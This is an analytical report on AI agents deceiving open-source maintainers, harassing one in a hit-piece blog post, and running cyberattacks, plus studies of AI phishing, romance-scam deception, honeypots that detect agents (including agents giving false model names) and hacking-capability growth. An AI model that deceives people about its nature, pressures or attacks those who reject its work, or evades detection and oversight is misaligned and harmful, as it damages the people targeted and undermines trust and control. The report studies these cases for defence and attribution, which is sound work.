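Most open-source maintainers are volunteers who never meet the people who send them code, so they rely heavily on a contributor's public record of accepted changes and past discussions. That record used to be a reasonable test of commitment because it took a person months to build, but an agent can work on dozens of projects in the same week.

The best-known abuse of this kind of trust was carried out without AI agents. In 2024, developers discovered a backdoor (a hidden way in) in xz, a compression tool used on many Linux systems. The attacker had joined the project as a helpful newcomer and made harmless changes until the maintainers trusted them with more access.

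Maintainers now also have less time to check newcomers. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reported in March that AI-written security reports, many of them lacking specific details, were flooding maintainers' inboxes. The Python plotting library matplotlib, downloaded about 130 million times a month, faced a similar surge of poor AI-written code. Its maintainers responded by requiring that every submission involve a human who understands the change, according to a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026).

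### Kai Gritun builds a reputation in two weeks

*AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* (Apostol, 2026) describes the security company Socket's findings about Kai Gritun, a GitHub account run by an AI agent. The account appeared on 1 February 2026 and within two weeks had opened 103 pull requests in 95 code repositories. Several projects accepted the agent's code, including the widely used programming tools Nx and ESLint Plugin Unicorn. The agent discussed its changes with the maintainers and refined them, but the maintainers did not know it was an AI.

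The agent then emailed maintainers to offer paid consulting, citing its accepted changes as credentials and asking for payment in cryptocurrency. One recipient was Nolan Lawson, a maintainer who works for Socket. The agent told him it was an AI, which neither its GitHub account nor its business website mentioned.

The agent's operator and instructions are unknown. Apostol writes that this happened "without human intervention", but someone may well have set up the business and told the agent to look for customers. A commercial motive explains the behaviour at least as well as preparation for an attack, since human freelancers also do free work to build a portfolio. An attacker would also have had little reason to tell Lawson the truth.

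No harm is known, and the accepted code met the projects' standards, but the maintainers lost the chance to decide whether they wanted an AI's contributions.

Apostol compares the case to xz, but the agent's record was much thinner than the xz attacker's. It averaged barely one proposal per repository, and one accepted fix does not normally earn a newcomer any authority over a project. The record would be more useful with other projects, whose maintainers would see accepted work in well-known software. The agent had also copied many popular repositories to its own account, which requires no approval and makes a profile look busier.

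### MJ Rathbun attacks a maintainer

In February, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun sent matplotlib a small speed improvement. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, recognised it as an AI agent and closed the request under the project's rule. The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping, and linked to it in the discussion. It had researched Shambaugh but got some facts wrong. It later published an apology but left the attack online.

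This was social engineering by pressure. MJ Rathbun barely hid that it was an AI, but it hid the identity of its operator, who contacted Shambaugh anonymously about a week later. According to Shambaugh's account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the operator called the project a "social experiment" and said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. The operator said that after that they mostly sent messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me".

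The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the free program also used in the Taiwan attack. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single provider has a full record that could confirm or refute the denial.

The operator also released the file that set the agent's personality. It contained instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down when right, but also to avoid being unpleasant to people. None of the instructions called for an attack, and Shambaugh found none of the usual tricks for getting past a model's safety training. The agent could edit the file, and the operator does not know when the line about not backing down appeared. A matching copy on the agent's blog is weak evidence that the released file is genuine, because the operator could post there too.

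Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that its operator ordered or approved the post, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reconstructs 59 hours of continuous activity, with the attack appearing eight hours in. This is good evidence that an agent was at work, since one person could hardly have kept that up by hand, but weaker evidence that nobody ordered the attack, which would have taken only one message. Willison (2026) thought an OpenClaw agent might do this by itself, but noted that an owner could easily prompt one to do it.

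If the operator is telling the truth, the agent attacked a real person outside any test and without the operator's approval. The operator still bears some responsibility for leaving the agent running for six days after the post. When the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator's only advice was to act more professionally.

The incident harmed Shambaugh's reputation and took up his time. He was unusually well prepared, because he knew how such agents worked and could publish a reply the same day. The technology site Ars Technica then made matters worse by publishing an article containing quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him, and had to retract it. Shambaugh has called this kind of personalised harassment "effective", but this attempt did not pressure him into accepting the code.

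### The Fedora agent

On 27 May 2026, Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for the Linux distribution Fedora, wrote to a contributor whose account was behaving oddly. He copied in the project's mailing lists. According to his messages to Fedora developers, the account had assigned itself dozens of bug reports that it had no power to resolve, wrongly closed reports, and given users confident but dubious advice, including advice to install a driver.

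The most serious problem was an incorrect fix for Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora. When a maintainer objected, the agent kept replying until the maintainer accepted the change. Williamson thought the replies had "overwhelmed" the maintainer. Kolman, a member of the Anaconda team, remembered them as slightly odd but plausible replies from what looked like an eager new contributor. It is therefore unclear whether the agent wore the maintainer down or persuaded them.

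The account holder replied that someone had stolen his credentials and that he had not been running the agent. Williamson was not convinced. The reply did not read like the man's earlier emails, and the GitHub account he now called his official one was an hour old. Williamson listed three possibilities:

- someone had hijacked the accounts, and the owner was back in control;
- the owner had been running the agent all along;
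- an attacker still controlled the accounts and was writing the replies.

Nobody has publicly established which is true, and no instructions to the agent have become public. The It's FOSS article *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* nevertheless presents the hijacking as fact.

Williamson found nothing "outright malicious" in the agent's work. Kolman pointed out that this offered little reassurance, because the preparation for the xz attack had looked much the same. A badly supervised agent that wants to fix bugs and an attacker's agent that is gathering trust may send the same code, and the difference may show only when the attacker uses that trust. The agent annoyed people by taking over dozens of bug reports, which is some evidence against a careful attacker, who would have had reason to avoid this.

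The known harm was modest. The agent took up a lot of reviewers' time, and the developers reversed its changes to Anaconda, though a later exchange among Fedora developers shows that two of the changes had already gone into a release. One developer who looked at the disputed fix thought it only set an option to its default value. *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* reports that the project also revoked the account's group privileges.

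Fedora then gave contributors with broad rights to change packages until 24 September to turn on two-factor authentication (Maxwell, 2026, *Two-factor authentication required for provenpackager members*). This protects valuable accounts, but it would probably not have prevented the episode, because much of the activity took place on GitHub and on Fedora's bug tracker, which has separate accounts. Two-factor authentication also doesn't stop an agent run by the account's real owner.

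### How often AI deception works in trials

The three cases do not show how often an agent succeeds in deceiving people, because nobody counted the failures or compared the agents with humans. Researchers have tried to measure this in controlled trials. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, emailed older volunteers and counted how many opened the links. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), volunteers chatted for a week with one human and one AI posing as human. Participants in *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) and *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) rated AI-written spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to one recipient.

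| Trial | Who took part | Comparison | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and Lermen | Older people in California | None | 108 people, 268 emails | 12 people (11%) opened a link |
| *Love, Lies, and Language Models* | Volunteers, mostly from a university community | Human chat partners | 22 people | 46% installed an app for the AI, 18% for the human |
| *Engineered Persuasion* | People rating emails | Four levels of personalisation | 1,436 ratings | In 36.9%, the person said they would open the link |
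| *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* | People rating emails | Archived phishing emails | 35 AI-written emails | People found the AI's emails less suspicious |

The 11% in the first trial is a share of people, most of whom received more than one email. The rate per email was about 4.5%. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises an ordinary phishing experiment on 7,225 American students, in which the average click rate was 13.3% and one message about course registration reached 37.3%. The groups and messages differ too much to rank AI against human writers, but the results show how much the click rate depends on the message. The older volunteers had also agreed to take part in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful.

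For the same reason, the trial is a poor guide to which model is most dangerous. Emails written by Meta's AI drew eight of the 12 clicks, while those from GPT and DeepSeek drew none. But Reuters, which worked with the researchers, reported that the trial tested only nine different emails, so a model could draw more clicks because one of its emails happened to offer something people wanted.

Reuters reports that in a trial Heiding ran in 2024, ChatGPT's phishing emails were as effective on university students as emails written by people. If that holds more widely, AI helps phishers mainly by saving them work.

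The two rating studies suggest that personal details make phishing emails more convincing. On a 100-point scale of convincingness, the most personalised emails in *Engineered Persuasion* scored 7.6 points higher than the least personalised. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, seven of the ten AI emails rated most suspicious were weakly personalised, compared with two of the ten rated least suspicious. That study's comparison with archived emails is less informative, because an archive of known phishing holds only messages that somebody recognised as phishing. Raters are also asked to look closely at an email, whereas a real recipient may be busy with something else.

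None of these email studies tested a phishing operation run by an agent. In the trial with older people, the AI wrote the text and the researchers did the rest. The espionage group GTG-20006, by contrast, used AI agents to run most of its phishing.

### A week of conversation with an AI

The chat experiment came closer to testing an agent's ability to keep up a deception. It examined whether AI could take over romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals befriend someone online for weeks and then steer them into a fake investment. Each participant texted with both partners for at least 15 minutes a day. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

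About ten of the 22 participants did so for the AI and four for the human. They also reported more emotional trust in the AI than in the human and sent it 70 to 80% of their messages. One called talking to it "almost addictive".

The comparison probably favours the AI. The human partners were university staff or associates who had six hours of training and did the chatting as part of their regular work, so they lacked a professional fraudster's experience and pressure to succeed. The two partners also recommended different apps, a productivity tool and a puzzle game, and some people may simply have preferred the productivity tool. With so few participants, a handful of different choices would have changed the result considerably.

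Some participants challenged the AI. One asked whether it was using AI to write its answers, and believed its reply that it was typing between work projects. Nearly everyone who had doubts decided that the partner was human. But when the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants picked the right one. The researchers attributed this mainly to hindsight. It may also mean that the signs were visible to anyone who knew to look for them, in which case a simple warning beforehand could have protected many participants.

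These challenges were milder than those agents met in open-source projects. The participants had agreed to keep talking, had nothing to lose and could not easily check what they were told. Sinan Can Demir, by contrast, could test the code that AISI's agent called clean. No trial described here tested whether an agent could keep deceiving someone who had evidence against it. The Fedora agent got its change accepted over a maintainer's objections, but this was only one case, and the purpose of the agent's operator is unknown.

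Evidence on voice fraud is even thinner. Heiding and Lermen tested only email, and the chat experiment did not allow calls or voice messages. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) examines how people perceive synthetic voices in phone-scam scenarios, which is a different question from whether a caller using one can talk them out of their money.

Heiding and Lermen argue that AI makes fraud much cheaper, but they do not calculate a cost per victim. The chat study provides some evidence on costs from interviews with 145 people with inside knowledge of romance-baiting compounds, where criminal groups force trafficked workers to run the scams. About 87% of the workforce handled the early conversations, which are the easiest part to automate. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. But none described a scam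 run entirely by AI, because trafficked workers still cost less than an AI model. The groups also left the final request for money to their most experienced staff.

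## How investigators tell an agent from a person

Fedora's developers could tell that an agent had been active, but not whether the account's owner or someone who had stolen his credentials was running it. In an intrusion, investigators likewise have to establish whether the attacker used a language model, whether the model acted without a person, and who is responsible. They can sometimes prove from a log that a model wrote every command without learning whether a person approved them. Even a full record of an agent's run may not include the name of whoever started it.

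News reports often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to all three. In *AI Agent Conducted a Cyberattack on Its Own*, Alger (2026) described a database theft in May 2026 as "driven entirely by AI". Sysdig, which discovered the theft, claimed this only for the part after the break-in. In Taiwan, the ministry and Dream agreed that agents had taken part but gave different accounts of how much people had done.

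### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence is generally better the closer it comes to the model itself. The table runs from the strongest kind to the weakest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's transcripts | That someone used the model, what they asked for and which steps the model chose | The person may also have worked by hand or with another company's model, or used a stolen account |
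| A session log from the attacker's machine | The same, for the sessions it covers | Messages may be missing, and the attacker could have edited the log |
| Files and instructions left on a server | Which tools someone installed and what they planned | The owner may have tested the tools without using them in the attack |
| Behaviour seen from outside | That the attack was probably automated, and sometimes that it adapted to what it found | A script may have done the work, or a person pasting in AI-written commands |

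Transcripts rank first as evidence because the provider records them, so an attacker cannot change them afterwards. They are less useful for identifying the attacker. Anthropic knew the online alias of one operator in the espionage group GTG-20006, but it still linked the group to the Russian state by its methods and targets, as an investigator without transcripts would have done. Outsiders can rarely read transcripts, which is one reason researchers doubted Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign.

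The intruder's behaviour is the only evidence most victims have. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns that Unit 42 tracked. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main measurements, which cover more than ten campaigns between July and September 2026. In each campaign, the attackers planted a backdoor in a website and then handed the work to an agent. The median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds when a person issued them and 1.4 seconds after the agent took over.

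That difference rules out a person typing each command, but it doesn't rule out a conventional script, as WannaCry showed. The agents also ran commands less continuously than the median suggests. One ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity, or roughly one every ten seconds, so it probably worked in bursts. The pauses could be the time the model took to generate its next step or the time a person took to decide what to ask for.

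In all the campaigns, the commands came with tidy section headings and unusually wordy comments, and in more than half, the scripts also contained notes explaining the agent's reasoning. This phrasing is a good sign that a model wrote the text, but it doesn't show whether an agent or a person ran the code during the attack, because people often paste AI-written code into their own scripts, comments included.

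How an attacker reacts to errors is more informative, because a script cannot improvise. In one of the campaigns, the attacker tried five different ways to gain higher privileges after earlier attempts had failed. A skilled person could do the same, but would need longer. An attack that is both fast and adaptive is therefore much more likely to involve an agent. Even then, a person may have been telling the agent what to do next. According to Faisal, people did this in these campaigns, for instance by directing an agent towards a payment system.

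### A database theft inferred from behaviour

Sysdig's case from 10 May depends on this kind of reasoning. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, describes an attacker who got into an unnamed victim's internet-facing notebook, a tool for writing and running code in a browser. The attacker took cloud credentials from it, used them to fetch a key to another server, and copied an internal database from there. Most of the evidence for an agent comes from the 113 seconds the attacker spent working on that last server.

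Clark points to four signs of an agent. First, the attacker requested six tables from the database by name, although nothing on the server revealed which application the database belonged to. The names resembled those in a popular tool for building AI workflows, but one has never existed in that tool, so the list looks like an educated guess. Second, a note in Chinese, meaning "See what else we can do", appeared among the commands. Third, the commands arranged and shortened their output in ways that suit a program reading it. Fourth, the attacker used what it found as it went along, trying a password on the database 13 seconds after reading it in a file.

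Each of these signs has an ordinary explanation. A person who has stolen many databases can guess table names too, and a model asked to write a script in advance might have left the note in it. Clark accepts that any one of the formatting habits could appear in a careful person's script, and that a script could pass a password from one step to the next. He bases his case on all the signs appearing together, in an attack on a system that the attacker did not seem to know.

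The combination is good evidence against a script that a person wrote beforehand, but weaker evidence against a person working closely with a model. Clark thinks the pace rules out the second possibility, though his report gives the pace both as one block of commands every ten seconds and as "sub-second". At ten seconds a block, a person could paste in prepared commands but would find it difficult to read each result and ask a chatbot for the next block.

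The timing of the earlier stages is also uncertain. Clark writes that the whole attack took under an hour, but his timestamps span about 69 minutes. He gives the pause before the attacker first used the stolen cloud credentials as four minutes in one place and 48 in another. The length matters because Clark thinks the attacker was moving the credentials from one set of tools to another during the pause, which a person could have done. The evidence therefore supports an agent at work for the last two minutes, and Clark's summary limits the claim to the later stages. He doesn't say who was responsible, and the Chinese note is little help because it could reflect the operator's language, the language of the instructions or the model's tendencies.

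### A session log that begins with one instruction

Unit 42 had far better material for a report it published on 30 July, having recovered settings, target lists and logs of an agent's sessions. A hacker in Zhuhai, China, was running the agent on a DeepSeek model through Hermes Agent, one of the free programs used in the Taiwan attack, and sending it orders over Telegram. When an order called for a file server, the agent started one in the wrong folder and exposed the hacker's whole workspace to the internet.

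One log, from 7 May, begins with a single task. The agent chose a type of software to attack, found 84 installations online and failed to break into any. It wrote that its chances there were "probably 0" and compared ten families of products to find something more widespread. It picked one with about 25,000 installations in China, sampled roughly 100 of them and checked the versions of about 40. Three looked vulnerable, but the agent could not get into those either, and the log ends while it is still looking.

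Sysdig had to infer from commands that something was making decisions. In this case, the log records the agent's written reasoning alongside its decisions, including the one to abandon the first target, so there is no serious doubt that a model was choosing its own steps.

Whether anyone intervened is less certain. Unit 42 writes that it could not recover any further input from the operator, but this does not prove there was none. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), a summary from 3 August by a university security centre, overstates this finding by saying that the operator sent one instruction and "walked away". Investigators cannot tell from the log whether the operator was watching and ready to step in. The workspace was also incomplete, because the operator had deleted at least one target list before the investigators saw it.

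The log also covers the part of the campaign that failed. Unit 42 confirmed stolen data from three organisations and commands run on 11 notebook servers, and attributed both to the hacker's manual work. Unit 42's claim that the agent did "hundreds of hours" of target analysis in minutes is hard to believe, since the agent checked about 40 machines and a search engine had supplied the lists.

The workspace shows how much more investigators can learn from a log than from a settings file. It held a history of ten entries for Anthropic's Claude Code, mostly connection tests, so Unit 42 could conclude that the hacker had barely used it. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it held only settings, which gave Codex full access to folders containing attack code. Unit 42 matched these folders to some of the successful attacks but could not verify that Codex had played any part in them.

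OpenAI, which could check its own records, told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules and that it had already disabled an account it believes belonged to the campaign. This makes it less likely that Codex helped the hacker much, but requests that looked harmless may still have gone through. UT Austin RSOC's unqualified statement that the hacker used neither tool for attacks is therefore too strong for Codex, though the evidence supports it for Claude Code.

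Andy Piazza of Unit 42 told IT Brew that his team could read the instructions the hackers were sending to their models. An investigator with only the victims' logs would not have seen these instructions, and might well have attributed both the manual break-ins and the agent's failed attempts to the same automated system.

### An extortionist's own account

The third case, which Unit 42 published on 2 September, lies between the other two. Attackers using agents got through an unnamed company's defences in under ten hours and then demanded money. Unit 42 first called this a ransomware attack and corrected itself the next day. Cornelißen (2026) compared the two versions in *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day* and found no mention of encryption in either, although several news outlets kept "ransomware" in their headlines.

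Unit 42 reported seeing calls to several AI models running in parallel, structured notes that passed information between agents, and scripts that it judged with high confidence to be AI-generated. Cornelißen also objects that the only evidence for AI is what the attacker told Unit 42 during negotiations, which overlooks these findings.

Calls to models during the attack are much better evidence than notes and AI-written scripts of this kind, which are now on the computer of almost any programmer who uses a coding assistant. The calls connect the models to the intrusion itself. Unit 42 published none of them and did not name the models, but it reports that the attacker used stolen keys to run AI services at the victim's expense, so the victim's records may contain some of the calls.

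Unit 42 writes in its opening sentence that the attacker breached the network "autonomously", but in the caption to its diagram that the human attacker set the objectives and made the consequential decisions. Cornelißen adds that the diagram shows the person judging which paths had worked and picking up tasks on which the agents were stuck, which again fits the operator role. The attacker had also told the agents to write the 80-page audit of the company's security that they left behind, though it might look like a machine's eccentricity.

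Unit 42 communicated with the attacker in writing but still has not publicly identified them. Sysdig had no contact with its attacker and could not name one either. Of the three investigations, only the one with the exposed workspace led to a particular person, through ordinary clues such as the hacker's aliases and public activity on GitHub.

### What honeypots can detect

A honeypot is a fake system that defenders set up to attract and study attackers. It can produce better behavioural evidence than a real break-in because its designers choose what the visitor has to do. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), the newest study, tests whether a honeypot can identify which model and harness an agent is using.

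The researchers built fake services that appeared to hold valuable credentials. To get them, a visitor had to state which model it was running on, write short texts such as a risk assessment, or both. They then ran agents based on 15 models against these services and tried to identify each agent's model from the name it gave, its writing style, or both. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

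| Evidence used | Correct, all 15 models | Correct, six models in a separate test | Correct, same six told to give a false name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated name | 84–90% | 95% | 8% |
| Writing style | 36–54% | 81% | 77% |
| Both combined | 90–92% | – | 8% |

The high combined score comes mostly from agents giving their real names. When the researchers instructed them to lie, they usually did, and the combined method failed too because it accepts any plausible name. Writing style remained a much more reliable signal. Its scores in the smaller test are inflated, however, because the classifier had already been given samples from all six models in the same honeypot.

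Agents also misnamed themselves without being told to lie. In 32% of runs, an agent gave at least one false name, and 13 of the 15 models at some point claimed to be the same retired version of Claude. The researchers could correct for much of this because they had a list of the names that agents commonly give falsely. An investigator who finds a model's name in an attacker's traffic has good reason to doubt it, particularly if the model is old and well known.

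The harness is harder to recognise from what an agent writes, so the researchers looked at how it handles technical problems, such as a command that takes too long. They picked the right harness out of four in 92% of runs. In 44% of runs they had a clear signal, which was always correct. Their other correct answers relied on weaker signs that could also have come from the model. Claude Code ran with only one model in this test, so its effects are hard to separate from that model's.

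All of this assumes that the visitor is an agent. Pasquini and colleagues did not send people or conventional scripts into their honeypots, so the 92% doesn't measure how well anyone can tell an agent from a human. Trace, an earlier system they describe, identified the right model family in 98% of sessions, but it was tested on seven models in a single scenario and had the same limitation.

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, also from November 2026, uses deception to protect websites. A language model plans decoys for a site, and software sends any visitor it has confirmed as an attacker to an isolated copy. In the experiments with ARTEX, a free attack program, the agents compromised none of the real targets once the decoys were in place. This defence does not depend on telling agents from people, since attackers of both kinds end up in the copy.

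Research on separating agents from other attackers goes back to *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024). Reworr and Volkov put deliberately vulnerable servers online and hid instructions there that a language model might follow but a script would ignore. They also measured how quickly the visitor responded, since a person who understood the hidden text would take longer to answer than a model. The test can't identify an agent that ignores the instructions, and two years later Pasquini and colleagues found hidden instructions generally unreliable against the most capable models, which had become better at recognising them.

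### Mistakes and imitation

False positives, which here are people or scripts that an investigator mistakes for agents, are a serious problem if agents are rare. Suppose one in every 1,000 visits to a honeypot comes from an agent, and a test catches 90% of agent visits while wrongly flagging 1% of all others. Out of 100,000 visits, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999, so only about one in 12 flagged visits would come from an agent. A test that is accurate in the laboratory can therefore still give a misleading count of AI attacks.

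Investigators of a single break-in have an advantage because they can look for several independent signs of an agent. Section headings, wordy comments and reasoning notes are not independent of one another, because they all come from the same writing habit. A script that an AI wrote but a person ran by hand could contain all three.

Investigators can miss an agent (a false negative) when it uses standard hacking tools, because it then leaves mainly the traces of those tools. Short sessions also give them little evidence, and three of the failures in the harness experiment were sessions of only four to six requests. Identifying agents by the headings and comments they write can also bias what firms report. If Unit 42 found some of its campaigns this way, its sample would leave out agents that write differently, and these traces would seem more common among agents than they are.

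Imitation can lead investigators to mistake an agent for a person or a person for an agent. Sinan Can Demir assumed that whoever was lying to defend malicious code was human, and later found that it was an agent. Scott Shambaugh thought it possible, though unlikely, that the account that attacked him was a person posing as an agent. An attacker might pose as a person to win a maintainer's trust, or as an agent to frighten a company into paying. Style and self-description are easy to fake, but records that the attacker does not control, such as a provider's transcripts, are harder to forge.

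### Why sophistication no longer points to a state

Investigators used to treat the quality of an attack as a clue to who was behind it, because skilled labour was expensive and governments could pay for more of it than most criminals. Attackers needed that labour to write custom tools, work inside several organisations at once and keep an operation going for weeks. The clue was always rough, since some criminal groups were rich and some state hackers were careless.

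Agents have reduced the effort that much of this work takes, and free software makes the method available to more people. Anthropic points to PentAGI, a free program that gives anyone who downloads it much of the harness behind the 2025 espionage campaign. ARTEX became available in July 2026, and *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* reports that both criminals and spies were using it by late August.

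Cairn has spread in the same way. It was used in the October attacks on online shops, and Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes its use against the kinds of organisation that spies traditionally target. So even a honeypot that correctly identifies a model and a harness has only identified software that thousands of people may be using.

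An attack that looks like the work of a team may now come from one person using AI. *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a case from the security firm Sygnia in which a lone attacker used AI to complete an attack in 72 hours that would normally take weeks. States can also use free tools and well-known flaws, so a crude attack is not evidence that no government was involved.

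Targets and motives have become relatively more useful to investigators. Few ordinary criminals would spend several days reconstructing the design of a drone's vision system, as GTG-20006 did. But the choice of target can also mislead. The hacker from Zhuhai spent several days on a Malaysian government body, yet Unit 42 describes him as an opportunist. Code from past attacks is also becoming a poorer guide, because agents write new code for each victim and leave less to match.

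### Five days without a culprit

The break-in at Hugging Face shows that investigators can identify an agent before they know who is running it. When the company disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026, it had already concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible and that someone had apparently built it on a harness for security research. Both conclusions were correct, but the company did not know who was running the system until OpenAI came forward on 21 July.

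For those five days, it was reasonable to suspect a criminal or a foreign government. The agents stole credentials and moved between servers as a hostile intruder would, so investigators could not have told from that behaviour that nobody had wanted Hugging Face attacked. After OpenAI's announcement, SANS Internet Storm Center wrote that there had been "no external adversary".

Identifying the model behind an agent does not always reveal who is operating it. If Hugging Face had recognised GPT-5.6 Sol, which some of the agents ran on, it would have learned who made the model, but would probably have looked for a customer who was misusing it. In fact, the maker was operating the agents itself. Looking for a customer would have been the right approach in the 2025 espionage campaign, where somebody outside Anthropic was directing Anthropic's model.

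Someone is still responsible for an attack that no human ordered. People at OpenAI chose the test, switched off the filters and kept the agents running, but a victim's logs don't record those decisions. Investigators can use the logs to show that an agent acted with nobody at the keyboard, but not to identify who could have prevented it.

OpenAI eventually settled the question of who had run the agents by admitting that it had. SANS advised readers to treat the company's statement as marketing until someone corroborated it, which was sensible in July, but METR has since confirmed the main events. The admission was also more credible from the start than the extortionist's boast to Unit 42, because it exposed OpenAI to investigations and lawsuits. A court in California is now considering whether the company is legally liable for what the agents did.

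## Estimating growth from the length of tasks agents complete

Researchers usually use tests to estimate how quickly agents are getting better at hacking, because an investigation can establish only what an agent did in one attack. They measure how long human experts need for each of a large set of tasks, then find the task length at which a model succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. That length is the model's time horizon. The doubling time is how long the best models' horizon takes to double.

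METR, one of the two non-profits that examined the Hugging Face agents, introduced the method in 2025. It based the measurement on the earlier idea of using human working time as a scale for AI ability, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) credits to the AI researcher Richard Ngo.

### How the method works

METR began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took a person about a second and the longest 30 hours. One three-second task was to pick out the shell script from a list of four files, and one eight-hour task was to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster. A computer could score every task.

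Professionals with an average of about five years' experience then made timed attempts at most of the tasks. METR used more than 800 of these attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. It set each task's length at the geometric mean of the successful times, which a few very slow attempts distort less than they would an ordinary average. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human times.

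METR next ran each model about eight times on each task and recorded every run as a success or a failure. It then fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's results, using this formula:

P(success) = σ((log h − log t) · β)

- P(success) is the probability that the agent completes the task.
- t is the length of the task in human time.
- h is the agent's 50% time horizon.
- β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
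- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

The task lengths are known, and h and β are set to the values that best fit the runs. When a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% point. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two counts the same as going from ten hours to 20.

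The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and draw a straight line through the points, which implies a constant doubling time. METR found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, between GPT-2 in 2019 and o3 in 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, and o3's was about 110 minutes.

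METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work unattended, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The length of Mythos 5's 34.5-hour run in AISI's July test is therefore not a measure of its time horizon.

### A worked example

METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. These two values are enough to recover the whole curve. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compares GPT-5's results with those of earlier models.

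In minutes, h is 137. At t = 25 the probability is 0.8, and σ(x) equals 0.8 when x is about 1.39. Since ln 137 − ln 25 is about 1.70, β is 1.39 / 1.70, or about 0.82. For an eight-hour task, t is 480 and ln 137 − ln 480 is about −1.25. Multiplying by β gives about −1.02, and σ(−1.02) is about 0.26. The curve gives GPT-5 about a 26% chance of completing a typical eight-hour task from METR's set, and about a 66% chance for a one-hour task.

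These percentages are averages over tasks that vary widely. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would help an attacker using an agent like this mainly on the last group.

### Converting a doubling time into yearly growth

If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. A doubling time of six months gives fourfold growth, and eight months gives about 2.8-fold. METR's original doubling time of seven months gives about 3.3-fold, as *METR time horizons now 10x year* calculates.

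Small differences in the doubling time compound quickly. A one-hour horizon grows to eight hours in two years if it doubles every eight months, but to about 34 hours if it doubles every 4.7 months. AISI has published both doubling times for hacking tasks, in estimates made only three months apart.

### Estimates for hacking tasks

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives the newest estimate. In each task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates of the time needed for the others. It limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and measured the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes.

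AISI calculated in February 2026 that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any single model gave a result between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A full confidence interval would be wider, because it would also cover errors in the human times and the choice of tasks. In November 2025, AISI had estimated eight months, the figure in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI regards the change as an acceleration, but such a large revision after three months also suggests that the estimate is less stable than the range of 4.1 to 5.0 months implies.

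Two models that AISI tested after February, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above the 4.7-month trend. AISI did not know whether they marked the start of a new, faster trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, but GPT-5.5 only two to three months ahead. The jump may therefore be due more to one unusually strong model than to faster progress across all models.

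Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, published the other main estimate of 2026. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that ten professional security experts took part. The study used seven existing benchmarks and a new dataset of 291 tasks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI 452* (2026) quotes a passage that gives a doubling time of 9.8 months for models released since 2019 and 5.7 months for those released since 2024. The two newest models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines.

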